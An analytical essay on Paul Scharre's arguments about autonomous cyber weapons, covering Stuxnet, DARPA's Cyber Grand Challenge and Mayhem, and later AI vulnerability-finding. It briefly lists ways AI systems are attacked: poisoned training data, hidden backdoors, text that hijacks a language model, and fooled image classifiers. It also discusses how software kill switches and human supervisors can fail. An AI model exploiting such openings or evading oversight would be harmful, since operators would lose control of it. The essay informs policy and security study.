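# Paul Scharre on autonomous cyber weapons, Stuxnet and the DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge

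## What did Paul Scharre argue about autonomous weapons in cyberspace?

Paul Scharre is an American defence analyst and a former US Army Ranger who served in Iraq and Afghanistan. He worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013, according to The Cipher Brief's *What Happens When Weapons Go to War*. TIME reports that he led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. He then joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank on military affairs, and was its executive vice president when he wrote *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026).

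Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) is about weapons that choose their own targets. Much of it concerns missiles, drones and ships, but the fourteenth chapter, "The Invisible War", covers computer networks. In it, Scharre argues that competition for speed will push people out of decisions about cyberattack and cyberdefence, as it already has in much stock trading. States' automated systems could then escalate a conflict faster than anyone could stop it, which he calls a "flash cyberwar".

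Malware is software designed to do harm or gain unauthorised access, and a worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Malware often gets in through a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner does not want. Scharre compares a vulnerability to a weak lock. An exploit is then a key made to fit that lock, and a patch is the repair. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. Scharre put the black-market price of one at up to $100,000. Some organisations also keep their most sensitive machines off the internet, a separation called an air gap.

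### Autonomous weapons and homing munitions

In Scharre's usage, an autonomous weapon searches for targets, decides to engage them and engages them on its own. People write the criteria it uses to recognise a target, but nobody chooses the particular radar or vehicle it hits. A homing munition also steers itself, but towards a target that a person has already chosen.

Scharre drew the contrast most sharply in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a February 2016 report for CNAS, by comparing two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes. To use it well, a crew must fire it at a known or likely radar, and can first consider whether that radar is in the middle of a town. The Israeli Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours, searching a wide area for any radar. Its operators judge only whether attacking radars somewhere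 in that area is acceptable. Even if the two carried the same sensor and targeting software, the Harpy would be riskier because it has more time and a larger area in which to find something it should not hit.

Scharre generalised the point in an April 2018 interview, C4ISRNET's *Five questions on autonomous weapons and the future of war*. He measured a weapon's freedom by how long and how widely it may search and by the range of targets it may attack. Time matters because circumstances can change after the human decision. Civilians may arrive, a soldier may surrender or the war may end. The gap between decision and attack is perhaps 90 minutes for a cruise missile and years for a landmine. He expected militaries to be more comfortable with weapons that have less freedom by all three measures. On this account, autonomy is a matter of degree, and software can be tightly limited by one measure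 but not by another. A worm, for example, may have a single permitted target and almost no limit on where it travels.

### The plan of "The Invisible War"

The chapter begins with the history of malware, from the Internet Worm of 1988, which reached about a tenth of the 60,000 computers then online, to the flood of junk traffic that shut down Estonian banks and media in 2007. It then discusses two cases at length. The first is Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges and that Scharre likens to a homing munition. The second is Mayhem, the program that won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for self-directed hacking systems.

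Scharre concludes from these cases that attackers need autonomy because malware behind an air gap cannot contact its operators for instructions, and that defenders need it because they face so many attacks. In 2015 he testified to a Senate committee beside Keith Alexander, a former head of the National Security Agency. Alexander said that the Department of Defense had 15,000 separate networks and that patching them by hand took months, and he wanted people "out of the loop".

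Scharre then describes three connections between autonomy and cyberspace. An enemy may hack an autonomous weapon. A defender may automate hacking back, which means responding to a cyberattack by attacking the computers it appears to come from. Offensive malware may also become more autonomous, perhaps enough to rewrite its own code to survive.

### Hacked autonomous weapons

Anything with a computer in it can be hacked, and Scharre sees no reason to think that autonomous weapons would necessarily be more vulnerable than other weapons. The F-35 fighter, for example, has a pilot but still has tens of millions of lines of code. In his view, autonomy instead changes how much damage a successful hack can do.

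Scharre compares a malfunctioning autonomous weapon to a runaway gun. When the catch that stops a machine gun from firing wears out, the gun keeps shooting after the gunner releases the trigger, until the ammunition runs out or someone breaks the belt. A malfunctioning autonomous weapon is more dangerous because it aims, so it keeps finding and hitting the wrong targets. A hacked one is worse still, because the enemy controls it and picks the targets.

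Most of Scharre's reasoning comes from the 2016 CNAS report. He uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon can do before anyone corrects it, which depends on its warhead, rate of fire, ammunition and reach, and on the delay before correction. An attacker who hacks the weapon can exploit all of these. The hack can also spread, because identical weapons run the same software and a flaw in one probably exists across the fleet. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. A soldier can also dismiss a radioed order to attack friendly forces as a clumsy trick, which Scharre doubts a machine could do.

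An enemy can also manipulate the weapon without breaking into its software, by feeding it false data (spoofing) or provoking it into a predictable reaction. Scharre cites an experiment in which image-recognition networks identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, in patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines. Given this evidence, he seems to concede too much when he says that autonomous weapons need not be easier to hack. He had written in 2016 that complexity makes vulnerabilities harder to find and correct, and a weapon that relies on a neural network to recognise its targets has an opening that a simpler weapon lacks. Scharre's 2026 CNAS essay gives a longer list of openings: poisoned training data, hidden backdoors, and malicious text that hijacks a language model.

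Cutting a weapon off from every network makes a break-in somewhat less likely but much more damaging. In the book, Scharre takes the idea of isolation from the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which one old warship survives an enemy virus because its computers have no link to the rest of the fleet. He answers that Stuxnet crossed an air gap. Malware can enter a weapon during maintenance or on a USB stick, and owners cannot call back a weapon that has no radio link. In the 2016 report, he called making a weapon fully autonomous for fear of hacking "a strange choice".

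Evidence from existing weapons supports the premise that militaries field vulnerable systems. In *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021) quotes a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor. Pentagon testers had "routinely found mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities" in weapons under development, while the officials in charge believed their systems were secure and dismissed some results as unrealistic. A 2021 follow-up noted some improvement, but programmes were still struggling to write security requirements into contracts. None of these findings involves an enemy turning a weapon on its owners. The closest incident in *Army of None* involves an American RQ-170 stealth reconnaissance drone that ended up in Iranian hands in 2011. American sources flatly rejected the claim that Iran had hacked it.

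A human supervisor helps only if an intruder cannot also disable the supervisor's controls. On a warship with the Aegis air-defence system, sailors can cut power to the launchers with a physical switch. Someone supervising a distant drone has to use software, and Scharre concedes that any software "kill switch" is vulnerable to the same bugs and intrusions as the weapon it is meant to stop.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, puts still less faith in the human supervisor. He warned in a report, described in Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), that by the time a decision reaches that person it is probably too late, so designers should plan for failure and build in safeguards from the start. His model is the protection of nuclear weapons, which ranges from physical controls to arms control between states. Danzig had made a related case about computers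 in general in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2015), a briefing on his report of the same name, which described a field with few red lines and less restraint than there is over physical force. According to a summary by the security consultancy Langner, the report's recommendations include setting a national standard that defines such red lines and deliberately giving up some benefits of computing to make key systems safer. For an autonomous weapon, that would presumably mean leaving out conveniences such as remote updates and fitting a cut-off that no software can override. These changes would make the weapon less capable, which is hard to accept for a military that fears a faster rival.

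### Why cyberspace worried him more

When C4ISRNET asked Scharre whether autonomous weapons were more worrying in cyberspace or in the physical world, he answered "Cyberspace for sure" and gave five reasons.

Scharre argued that autonomy was arriving sooner in cyberspace than in the physical world, because software does not have to cross rough ground as a robot does. Events in cyberspace can also move at machine speed, which gives both sides a stronger motive to delegate decisions to machines than they have elsewhere. Bradford Tousley, who ran DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, told Scharre for the book that a hypersonic munition might need 20 minutes to cover 700 miles, whereas a bad event in cyberspace can happen in milliseconds. Scharre was also concerned about scale. Worms, unlike robots, can copy themselves, and the Conficker worm of 2008 infected millions of computers. He added that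 so much now runs over the internet that shutting it off would cripple a modern country even without an attack on its power grid. Finally, the Pentagon policymakers he spoke to seemed less concerned about losing control in cyberspace than elsewhere, and he thought they dismissed the risk because it was not physical.

Speed and self-copying are the strongest of these, because they follow from the nature of cyberspace and would hold whatever governments did. Dependence makes any large cyberattack more serious, whether people or programs direct it. The remark about officials is an impression from private conversations that outsiders cannot check, though the Pentagon's written policy has a gap on the same point.

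### The cyber exemption in Directive 3000.09

Scharre helped write that policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It governs how the American armed forces develop and use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but expressly excludes "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". In *Army of None*, Scharre explains that the drafters left these out because they already expected bureaucratic trouble getting any policy on autonomy approved, not because they thought autonomous cyber weapons were unimportant. He believes that including cyber operations would very likely have left them with no policy at all.

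The department replaced the directive on 25 January 2023 but kept the exemption. The revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" first among its exemptions. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) judged that the revision did not radically change the original policy. The 2023 text appears to still be in force, since ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026) calls Directive 3000.09 the Pentagon's overarching framework for autonomous weapons.

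The exemption covers cyber weapons, but physical weapons must still be protected against hacking. The Department of Defense requires the weapons its policy covers to have anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm an intruder could cause. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. These limits are close to Scharre's own measures of freedom. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and senior approval again before fielding. None of these provisions apply to self-directed malware, though other rules may apply to cyber operations.

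### How much officials would delegate

Scharre found that senior officials disagreed about autonomy in cyberspace. Tousley and Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, both named cyberspace and electronic warfare as areas where they would accept more autonomy, but Tousley would accept it only for defence. "The goal is not offense", he told Scharre.

Work, who was two levels above Tousley, would go further and let a machine decide on a cyber counterattack. He regarded this as defence too, and compared it with Aegis, in that a machine may choose targets in the narrow cases where "all of the people who are coming at you are bad guys". He also described the danger that a machine under cyberattack might strike back and disable a control system that turns out to belong to an aircraft, causing a crash that no one had decided to cause. Work trusted automated safeties and human oversight to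 control such risks, and called the human in front of the machine "the ultimate circuit breaker".

His comparison with Aegis is weaker than it looks. A missile flying at a ship is a threat no matter who fired it, and the ship fires at the missile itself. A cyberattack often comes through computers hijacked from uninvolved owners, so an automatic counterattack may hit those owners. Work's human circuit breaker would also have to act within milliseconds, the speed that made automation attractive.

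## Was Stuxnet an autonomous weapon?

Stuxnet was a worm that sabotaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at its Natanz plant. A Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010, at least a year after its release. Scharre writes that it had "a tremendous amount of autonomy" but also likens it to a homing munition. Two technical studies can be used to check his account. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien of the security company Symantec, analyzes the code. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) combines the code with evidence about the plant.

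### How it worked

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it at very high speed inside a rotor, and the rotors at Natanz broke easily. Iran operated its centrifuges in groups of 164, and small industrial computers made by Siemens controlled their speed and valves. Engineers program these controllers from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops, which gave the attackers a way in.

In a reconstruction it calls speculative, Symantec says the worm probably entered on a USB drive, perhaps through an unwitting contractor. It then copied itself to other computers on the same local network and to USB drives plugged into them, with the help of four zero-days. On each computer it looked for the Siemens programming software, which it used to find controllers set up in one particular way. When it found them, it briefly ran the centrifuges well above their normal speed. About a month later it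 slowed them almost to a stop and then sped them up again. The first change strained the rotors, and the second took them through speeds at which they vibrate and can crack.

Scharre is correct that Stuxnet showed the plant's operators false readings, but his explanation merges two attacks. He says the worm recorded normal operations and played them back, like a fake surveillance video in a bank heist. According to Langner, this is the most common technical mistake about Stuxnet. The recording belonged to an older attack, which closed valves so that gas pressure built up in the centrifuges. Its code was still present in the version found in 2010 but no longer ran. The later attack, which changed the centrifuges' speed, suspended the plant's own control program, so any display would have kept showing the last speed it had received. Centrifuges normally spin at a constant speed, so a frozen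 number gave the operators little reason to suspect an attack.

The valve attack came from an earlier version of the worm. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, found that this version was in use by November 2007 and in development as early as November 2005. It spread only through infected project files for the Siemens software. In 2009 the makers switched to the speed attack, in a version whose sabotage was much simpler but which spread much more aggressively. Langner suspects that they had lost their direct route to the plant's computers and needed the worm to reach them by spreading on its own.

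### Acting without contact

The makers could send Stuxnet new instructions through servers on the internet, but the computers used to program the controllers probably had no connection. Symantec explains that the makers therefore had to put everything needed for the sabotage into the worm itself. Copies on the same local network could update one another, so a newer version carried in by hand could update older ones. But nobody could correct a mistake during the attack, so testing was very important. Langner argues that the makers must have had a working set of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty ones respond differently.

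Stuxnet's makers also had no way to call off the attack. Langner found nothing in the worm that could remove the sabotage code from a controller. Unless they warned Natanz, the most the makers could do was stop sending new attack routines. In August 2010 Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked traffic to the makers' servers, and after that Stuxnet ran entirely on its own.

Scharre credits Stuxnet's makers with three safeguards, but Symantec's findings make each look weaker than he suggests. He says Stuxnet did nothing on a computer without the right kind of controller. It didn't sabotage anything on those computers, but it still hid itself, kept spreading and, where it could, reported the computer's name and address to its makers.

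Scharre also says that each copy could spread by USB to only three other machines. According to Symantec, a copy on a USB drive deleted itself from the drive after the third infection. This limited each drive, but an infected computer could pass the worm to many drives, and the limit did not apply to spread across local networks. Even if each infected computer infected only three others, the tenth round alone would reach 59,049 computers.

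The last safeguard was a stop date, 24 June 2012, when Scharre says the worm would erase all copies of itself. Symantec says only that, after that date, the worm would exit instead of infecting a computer. This would stop the spread, but if Langner is right, the code already in the controllers would have stayed there.

By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, about 60 per cent of them in Iran, and the infections had reached more than 155 countries. The true figure was presumably higher, since the count covered only computers that could contact the makers' servers. Each copy carried a record of the machines it had passed through, which Symantec used to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.

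emptywheel's *Are Escaped Zoo Animals Autonomous?* quotes *New York Times* reporter David Sanger's account of how the worm got out. In his account, officials told President Obama in the summer of 2010 that a coding error had let it spread to an engineer's computer connected to the centrifuges. Langner says this cannot be true, because an infected controller held only the sabotage code, not the part that spreads. He thinks contractors carried Stuxnet on their laptops to other clients, and that it travelled further through remote connections between company networks. Symantec likewise found that Stuxnet spread only over local networks, and attributed its wider spread to links between partner organisations.

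Langner's explanation fits the code better. Stuxnet's makers also built in a way to monitor infections, so he concludes that they expected and accepted some spread to uninvolved computers. If so, the infections abroad were a side effect of the design rather than a malfunction, although nothing in the design limited how far they could spread.

### Damage and authorship

Chris Morton, in *A Fierce Domain*, estimates that Stuxnet made nearly 1,000 of Iran's 9,000 centrifuges unusable. *The Story of the Secret Cyber Attack on Iran's Nuclear Sites* (2025) puts the number destroyed at over 1,000. Scharre says only that infections appear to be correlated with a sharp fall in the number of operating centrifuges.

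His caution is justified. Langner points out that there is no information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems international inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had another cause. Iran's centrifuges were an obsolete design that broke down constantly. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 running and another 5,000 in reserve, so losing every working machine would not have ended the programme. Langner believes the makers wanted to wear the centrifuges out slowly and make the engineers doubt their own competence. He estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back two years, a surprisingly firm figure given his doubts about what happened at the plant.

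Ivanka Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive". She judged the 2009 version of Stuxnet neither very effective nor well timed, and thought it might even have benefited Iran on balance. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. This growth makes a crippling blow very unlikely, but it does not show that Stuxnet failed, because the stock might have grown faster without it. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, whom the Cato Institute also quotes, concluded that Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment temporarily, which seems about as much as the evidence supports.

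Lindsay (2013) also argues in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* that such weapons are so complex to build that they slightly strengthen states that are already strong, and that attack is harder than people generally assume. Scharre expected others to use Stuxnet's published code as a blueprint. Langner's view is closer to Scharre's. He agrees that this attack needed a state's resources, because the target was secret and unique, but power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a handful of suppliers. An attacker willing to accept a less certain result could reuse the methods at much lower cost.

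Scharre reported in 2018 only that specialists suspected the United States, Israel or both of creating Stuxnet, but he could have said more. Much stronger evidence had been public since June 2012, when Sanger described a covert American operation called Olympic Games. Langner estimated that perhaps five to ten high-ranking officials had talked to Sanger. Jason Healey, who worked on cyber policy at a Washington think tank, treated Stuxnet as a joint American and Israeli operation in the Atlantic Council's *Stuxnet and the Dawn of Algorithmic Warfare* (2013). Sanger's officials are unlikely to have been wrong about who was behind the worm, though they may have been wrong about how it escaped.

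### Homing munition or autonomous weapon

Scharre writes that "A human chooses the target and Stuxnet conducts the attack." By his definition, this makes Stuxnet less than fully autonomous. The makers' methods support his view. They first infected a few organisations that were probably close to the target plant, and they knew the plant's equipment in great detail.

But Scharre's homing munitions can also search only briefly and over a small area. The version of Stuxnet released in March 2010 had 27 months before its stop date. It had no geographical boundary, only the practical limit that it needed a shared network or a USB drive for each step. Of Scharre's three measures of freedom, Stuxnet was tightly limited only in its range of targets. That range was narrower than the HARM's or the Harpy's, because Stuxnet would sabotage only one configuration of controller.

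A missile's crew has to know where the target is because the missile has little time to search for it. A worm can search for years using almost no resources, so its makers can know exactly what they want to hit without knowing how to reach it, or even where every example of it is. Langner observes that the later version could have spread into secret nuclear sites that its makers did not know about. If one of those sites had used the same equipment in the same arrangement as the intended target, Stuxnet would have attacked it without anyone having chosen it, much as a Harpy attacks whichever radar it finds. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility is a real problem for the comparison with a homing munition.

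The change between versions also fits badly with the comparison. Scharre writes that "it is freedom, not intelligence, that defines an autonomous weapon". The valve attack was more sophisticated, closely monitoring pressure and the centrifuges' condition, but someone had to deliver it. The speed attack was crude but could spread by itself, which makes it the more autonomous version by Scharre's own test.

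Healey went further and called Stuxnet apparently the first autonomous weapon, with "an algorithm, not a human hand, pulling the trigger". He thought its makers had three good reasons to trust it: they had tested it thoroughly against criteria found only in Iranian nuclear facilities, it operated in a closed network, and it would deactivate itself if something went wrong. The testing seems to have worked, since Healey reports no physical damage outside Iran. The other two reasons look weak given the technical record, because the network was open to contractors' laptops and the stop date gave the makers no way to intervene.

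Lawyers have given Stuxnet a similar label for different reasons. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) count a system as autonomous if it can perform some task without real-time interaction with a human operator. They call Stuxnet an autonomous cyber capability because it needed human help to get into the plant but then manipulated data without instructions. They add that it was arguably the first highly autonomous weapon, depending on what counts as a weapon.

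Their definition is very broad, since a HARM and most malware also steer themselves without an operator. The definition is more useful when applied to one function at a time, as the editors recommend, because a system can be highly autonomous in one function and not at all in another. Stuxnet had great freedom in where it went and when it struck, but none in deciding what kind of equipment to destroy. This description fits it better than either label. Scharre's comparison describes the makers' intentions well, but it suggests that they had more control over the worm than they did.

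Whether Stuxnet counts as autonomous also has limited legal importance. Liivoja and Väljataga hold that people make the decision to use an autonomous system and can be held responsible for it. They also argue that a state can breach another's sovereignty unintentionally. If any of Stuxnet's infections abroad amounted to such a breach, its makers could not excuse themselves by saying that the worm had spread there on its own.

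### The first cyber weapon

Scharre called Stuxnet "the first cyberweapon" because it used software to sabotage an industrial control system, which specialists had thought possible but had never seen. In April 2026 researchers at the security company SentinelOne described older sabotage malware, fast16, which they dated to 2005. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it tampered with software for high-precision calculations and spread by itself, so that computers across a facility would produce equivalent wrong results. Repeating a calculation on a colleague's machine would then not have revealed the error.

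The origin and target of fast16 are less certain. SecurityWeek notes that the name appeared in a leak of National Security Agency hacking tools, and that SentinelOne found signs of American authorship. Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026), considers it almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and says it was used against Iran. Reversemode's independent analysis (2026) considers the Iranian connection plausible but unproven. The connection rests partly on a public reference in which Iranian scientists acknowledged using one of the simulation programs that fast16 may have targeted.

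Scharre could not have known about fast16 in 2018, but his claim now needs narrowing. If a cyber weapon is any software built for sabotage, Stuxnet was probably not the first, though work on it had begun by November 2005, so the two may have been close in age. Lindsay more safely describes Stuxnet as the first known network attack to cause physical damage across international boundaries. Fast16 also shows that attackers were leaving sabotage to self-spreading software years before Stuxnet was discovered. Fast16's effects would have been harder to contain than Stuxnet's, because a false calculation can affect anything engineers later build from it.

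## What did Mayhem do in the Cyber Grand Challenge, and what can such systems do now?

People found the vulnerabilities Stuxnet used, wrote its exploits and chose the equipment it would sabotage, all in advance. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge tested whether a program could find, exploit and patch vulnerabilities by itself. DARPA called such a program a cyber reasoning system. The winner, Mayhem, came from ForAllSecure, a company led by David Brumley, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Brumley and Mike Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, are Scharre's main sources on where this technology was heading.

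### The contest

More than 100 teams registered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Lunge Technology's online record of the event, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, shows that it ran for 96 rounds in just over nine hours. According to DARPA (2016), the winner received $2 million, the runner-up $1 million and the third team $750,000.

Each machine ran its own copies of the same small network programs. It had to keep them working, protect them from the other six machines and break into its rivals' copies. Specialists had written the programs for the contest and planted flaws in them, some modelled on famous ones. Dark Reading reports that six of the seven machines patched the flaw exploited by SQL Slammer, a worm that hit 75,000 computers in under ten minutes in 2003.

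An air gap separated the machines from the internet and from their makers. Vamosi, in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a podcast from ForAllSecure itself, describes a robotic arm that carried discs of data out of the closed area for scoring. DARPA had built a simplified operating system for the event, so no team could win with tools it already had. Scharre says the machines would need re-engineering before they could search for flaws in Windows, Linux or Mac software.

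To score for an attack, a machine had to prove that a flaw was serious. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), the designers' account of the scoring, describes two kinds of proof. A machine could crash a rival's program while controlling two values inside the processor, which represented taking over a computer. Or it could read four bytes from a protected area of memory, which represented stealing a secret.

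### Why a patch could cost more than it saved

The organisers scored every program in every round with one formula:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched program stopped working properly, slowed by more than 5 per cent or used too much memory. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program and 1 otherwise. Evaluation started at 1 and rose by one sixth for each of the six rivals whose copy the machine broke into. A machine could therefore score at most 400 points, and one that did nothing still scored 200, or 100 if a rival broke in. Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, in which it scored nothing.

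Suppose a program stays in the game for ten rounds and the machine never uses it to attack anyone. The machine can leave the program alone or, in the first round, install a patch that blocks all attacks. The table also includes a slow patch, with an illustrative availability of 0.8.

| Choice | Total if no rival can break into the original | Total if a rival can break into the original every round |
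|---|---|---|
| Leave the program alone | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Install a patch with no slowdown | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Install a patch that cuts availability to 0.8 | 1,440 | 1,440 |

The slow patch improves a machine's score only if rivals would otherwise break in during at least six of the ten rounds. Few programs in the final faced that much danger. Price and colleagues found that the machines proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 sets of programs, so waiting for an attack before patching would have scored better than patching in advance. One machine nevertheless replaced all but three of its programs, apparently whether or not anyone had attacked them.

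The scoring also had a loophole. The designers wanted machines to repair particular flaws, so they penalised the extra memory and processing time that general-purpose defences need. But they had padded the tiny programs with useless data and calculations, and teams learned to remove this padding to offset what the defences used. Good scores for patched programs are therefore weak evidence that a machine identified the flaw.

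In *The Only Winning Move* (2016), fuzyll, a practitioner, used the data DARPA released to calculate that a machine that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points and come third. Mayhem scored 270,042 and the runner-up, Xandra, 262,036, out of a possible 568,800. The figure for doing nothing may be too high, because some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked against unpatched ones. Even so, Mayhem probably did only modestly better than an idle machine would have. Walker, by contrast, called the contest a proof of principle and the beginning of "a revolution in software security" in DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). He compared it with the Wright brothers' first flight, which was short but soon led to much more.

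### How Mayhem found flaws

Mayhem began as a research tool at Carnegie Mellon. Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues described an early version in their 2012 paper *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*. It worked on compiled programs without their source code and relied on a method called symbolic execution.

For example, a toy program might ask for a whole number, multiply it by 3 and add 7, then crash if the result is 3,052 and otherwise print it. A tester who tries random numbers up to a million has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the crash with each try. A symbolic executor instead treats the input as an unknown, x. At the check on the result, it records two possible paths, one where 3x + 7 = 3,052 and one where 3x + 7 ≠ 3,052. It then passes the first equation to a solver, which finds that x = 1,015 causes the crash.

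Real programs contain many such branches, and each can double the number of paths, so thirty in a row can produce more than a billion. A tool that follows every path at once runs out of memory, while one that follows a single path at a time has to keep restarting the program. Mayhem followed many paths at once until memory ran short, then saved some to disk and returned to them later. When it reached a suspicious point, it added the conditions under which an attacker would gain control of the program. Any input that satisfied all the conditions was a working exploit.

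Cha and colleagues tested Mayhem on 29 vulnerable programs and obtained an exploit for each, in between about two seconds and nearly four hours. Two of the flaws were zero-days. In ten cases, however, the researchers gave Mayhem an input that already crashed the program, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. This version also could not analyse programs whose parts run at the same time and affect one another, and it did not attempt to bypass the standard defences of modern operating systems.

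Mayhem was useful despite these limits because it was fast and cheap. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes a study in which Mayhem spent about five minutes of computing time on each of 37,391 Debian Linux programs. Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that would let an attacker run commands, at $21 per exploit.

For the contest, the team combined symbolic execution with fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program large amounts of random or invalid data and watches for crashes. Defense One (2016) explains that the fuzzer, called Murphy, and the symbolic executor shared their most interesting inputs through a database. The fuzzer found simple bugs quickly, while the symbolic executor could get deep into a program but was often too slow to explore all the code there. By Brumley's count, fuzzing found 67 per cent of the bugs and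 symbolic execution 33 per cent. These shares understate the contribution of symbolic execution, because it often reached a promising part of the code where the fuzzer then found the bug.

### How Mayhem chose its moves

Mayhem prepared several patches for each program. Some were general protections, which Brumley compares to seat belts, and others added a check where Mayhem had found a specific bug. It tested each patch on inputs it had generated from the original program, to see whether the program still worked and how much it slowed down. If a patch slowed the program by more than 5 per cent, keeping the flawed original could be the better choice.

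Mayhem also had to estimate whether an attack was coming. Alex Rebert, who led the team, told Vamosi that Mayhem was more likely to patch a bug it had found within seconds, on the assumption that rivals would find it too. When Mayhem could crash a rival's program but not exploit the flaw, it sent the crashing input anyway, to try to make the rival waste a round on a patch.

Brumley called the next stage "counter-autonomy", which means exploiting flaws and predictable behavior in an opponent's automated system rather than in the software it protects. Scharre writes that counter-autonomy was not part of the contest, but teams did use simple versions of it. Mayhem's provocations were one example. Price and colleagues describe another, in which a team put a harmless decoy flaw into most of its patched programs and several rivals wasted attacks on it.

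Walker thought the contest was important because the machines created knowledge. They found flaws that nobody had described to them and wrote their own exploits and patches. Unlike Stuxnet, Mayhem could choose which flaw to use and when to attack. DARPA had set everything else, including the opponents, the network and the kinds of attack that counted.

### A breakdown, a win and a last place

More than halfway through the final, Mayhem stopped submitting patches and attacks. Its makers noticed because it normally sent some traffic in every round, if only to confuse rivals. They never established the cause, but team members told Vamosi that Mayhem seemed to be receiving data faster than it could process it and sending answers for rounds that had already ended. The team asked to restart it, but Walker refused because the rules allowed no human help, which he said sometimes means that autonomous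 systems fail.

Mayhem won partly because it lost little by being inactive. By fuzyll's figures, it led Xandra by about 9,900 points after round 60 and still led by 8,006 at the end. The contest awarded points for staying still, but a real network would get no such benefit if its defences stopped during an attack. Scharre's account of the contest leaves out the breakdown, though it would have helped his argument, because the winning system failed in a way its makers had not foreseen and they could only watch.

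Mayhem then entered the human contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference held in Las Vegas the same week. Walker had told DARPA that any result except last place "would be shocking". In the final table, which Brumley reprints, Mayhem came last of 15 teams with 72,047 points. The team above it had 73,368 and the winners, from Carnegie Mellon, had 113,555. Brumley says that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days. It also produced an exploit for a line of code that the Carnegie Mellon team had suspected but could not work out how to attack.

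Brumley told Scharre that Mayhem was roughly as good as a "competent" security professional "just fresh out of college". The comparison is fair for overall results, though Mayhem's abilities were much more uneven than a graduate's. It could trace complicated conditions in a fraction of a second and repeat the work across thousands of programs, but it looked only for the types of flaw that people had programmed it to find, so it could not invent a new type of attack.

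### Walker's forecast about code

Scharre wondered whether malware could use Mayhem's methods on itself and evolve to survive. Walker answered that such methods would let a program patch its own vulnerabilities but not write new code to pursue a goal. Writing new code for a goal would require inventing a field of "code synthesis", which he compared to predicting time travel. "We don't have a path", he said. Scharre was less sure, and thought recent progress in machine learning made such software conceivable.

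Scharre was right. Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and code, now write working programs from a description of what they should do. Walker may have been correct that Mayhem's techniques did not lead to this ability, but another line of research did.

DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, shows how much language models changed the field. The final, in August 2025, used real open-source software instead of small programs written for a game. The organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams' systems found 54 of them (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent), at a cost of about $152 per successful task. A separate DARPA announcement gives higher rates, 86 and 68 per cent, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier.

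The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, by ARPA-H, the health research agency that worked with DARPA on the contest, says that 12 were in Java software and six in C software. The teams supplied 11 patches, all for the Java software. These patches are only modest evidence against Walker, since a patch can be a single line and the systems combined language models with older methods of analysis.

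Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is stronger evidence. Anthropic withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding vulnerabilities, and said it had found them in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos could also write exploits, which are new code with a definite goal. In one of Anthropic's tests, on a simplified copy of part of the Firefox browser, it took full control in 72.4 per cent of attempts. However, nearly all the successes used the same two bugs, and without them the rate fell below 5 per cent.

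Later results did not depend on that test. Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla said it had used Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. In May, employees of the security company Calif announced that they had used Mythos to create an exploit affecting Apple's M5 chips. In 2016, Mayhem would have had to be rebuilt to attack an ordinary Windows computer, but ten years later a general-purpose model can work on the browsers and chips that people use.

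### Who gains more from automation

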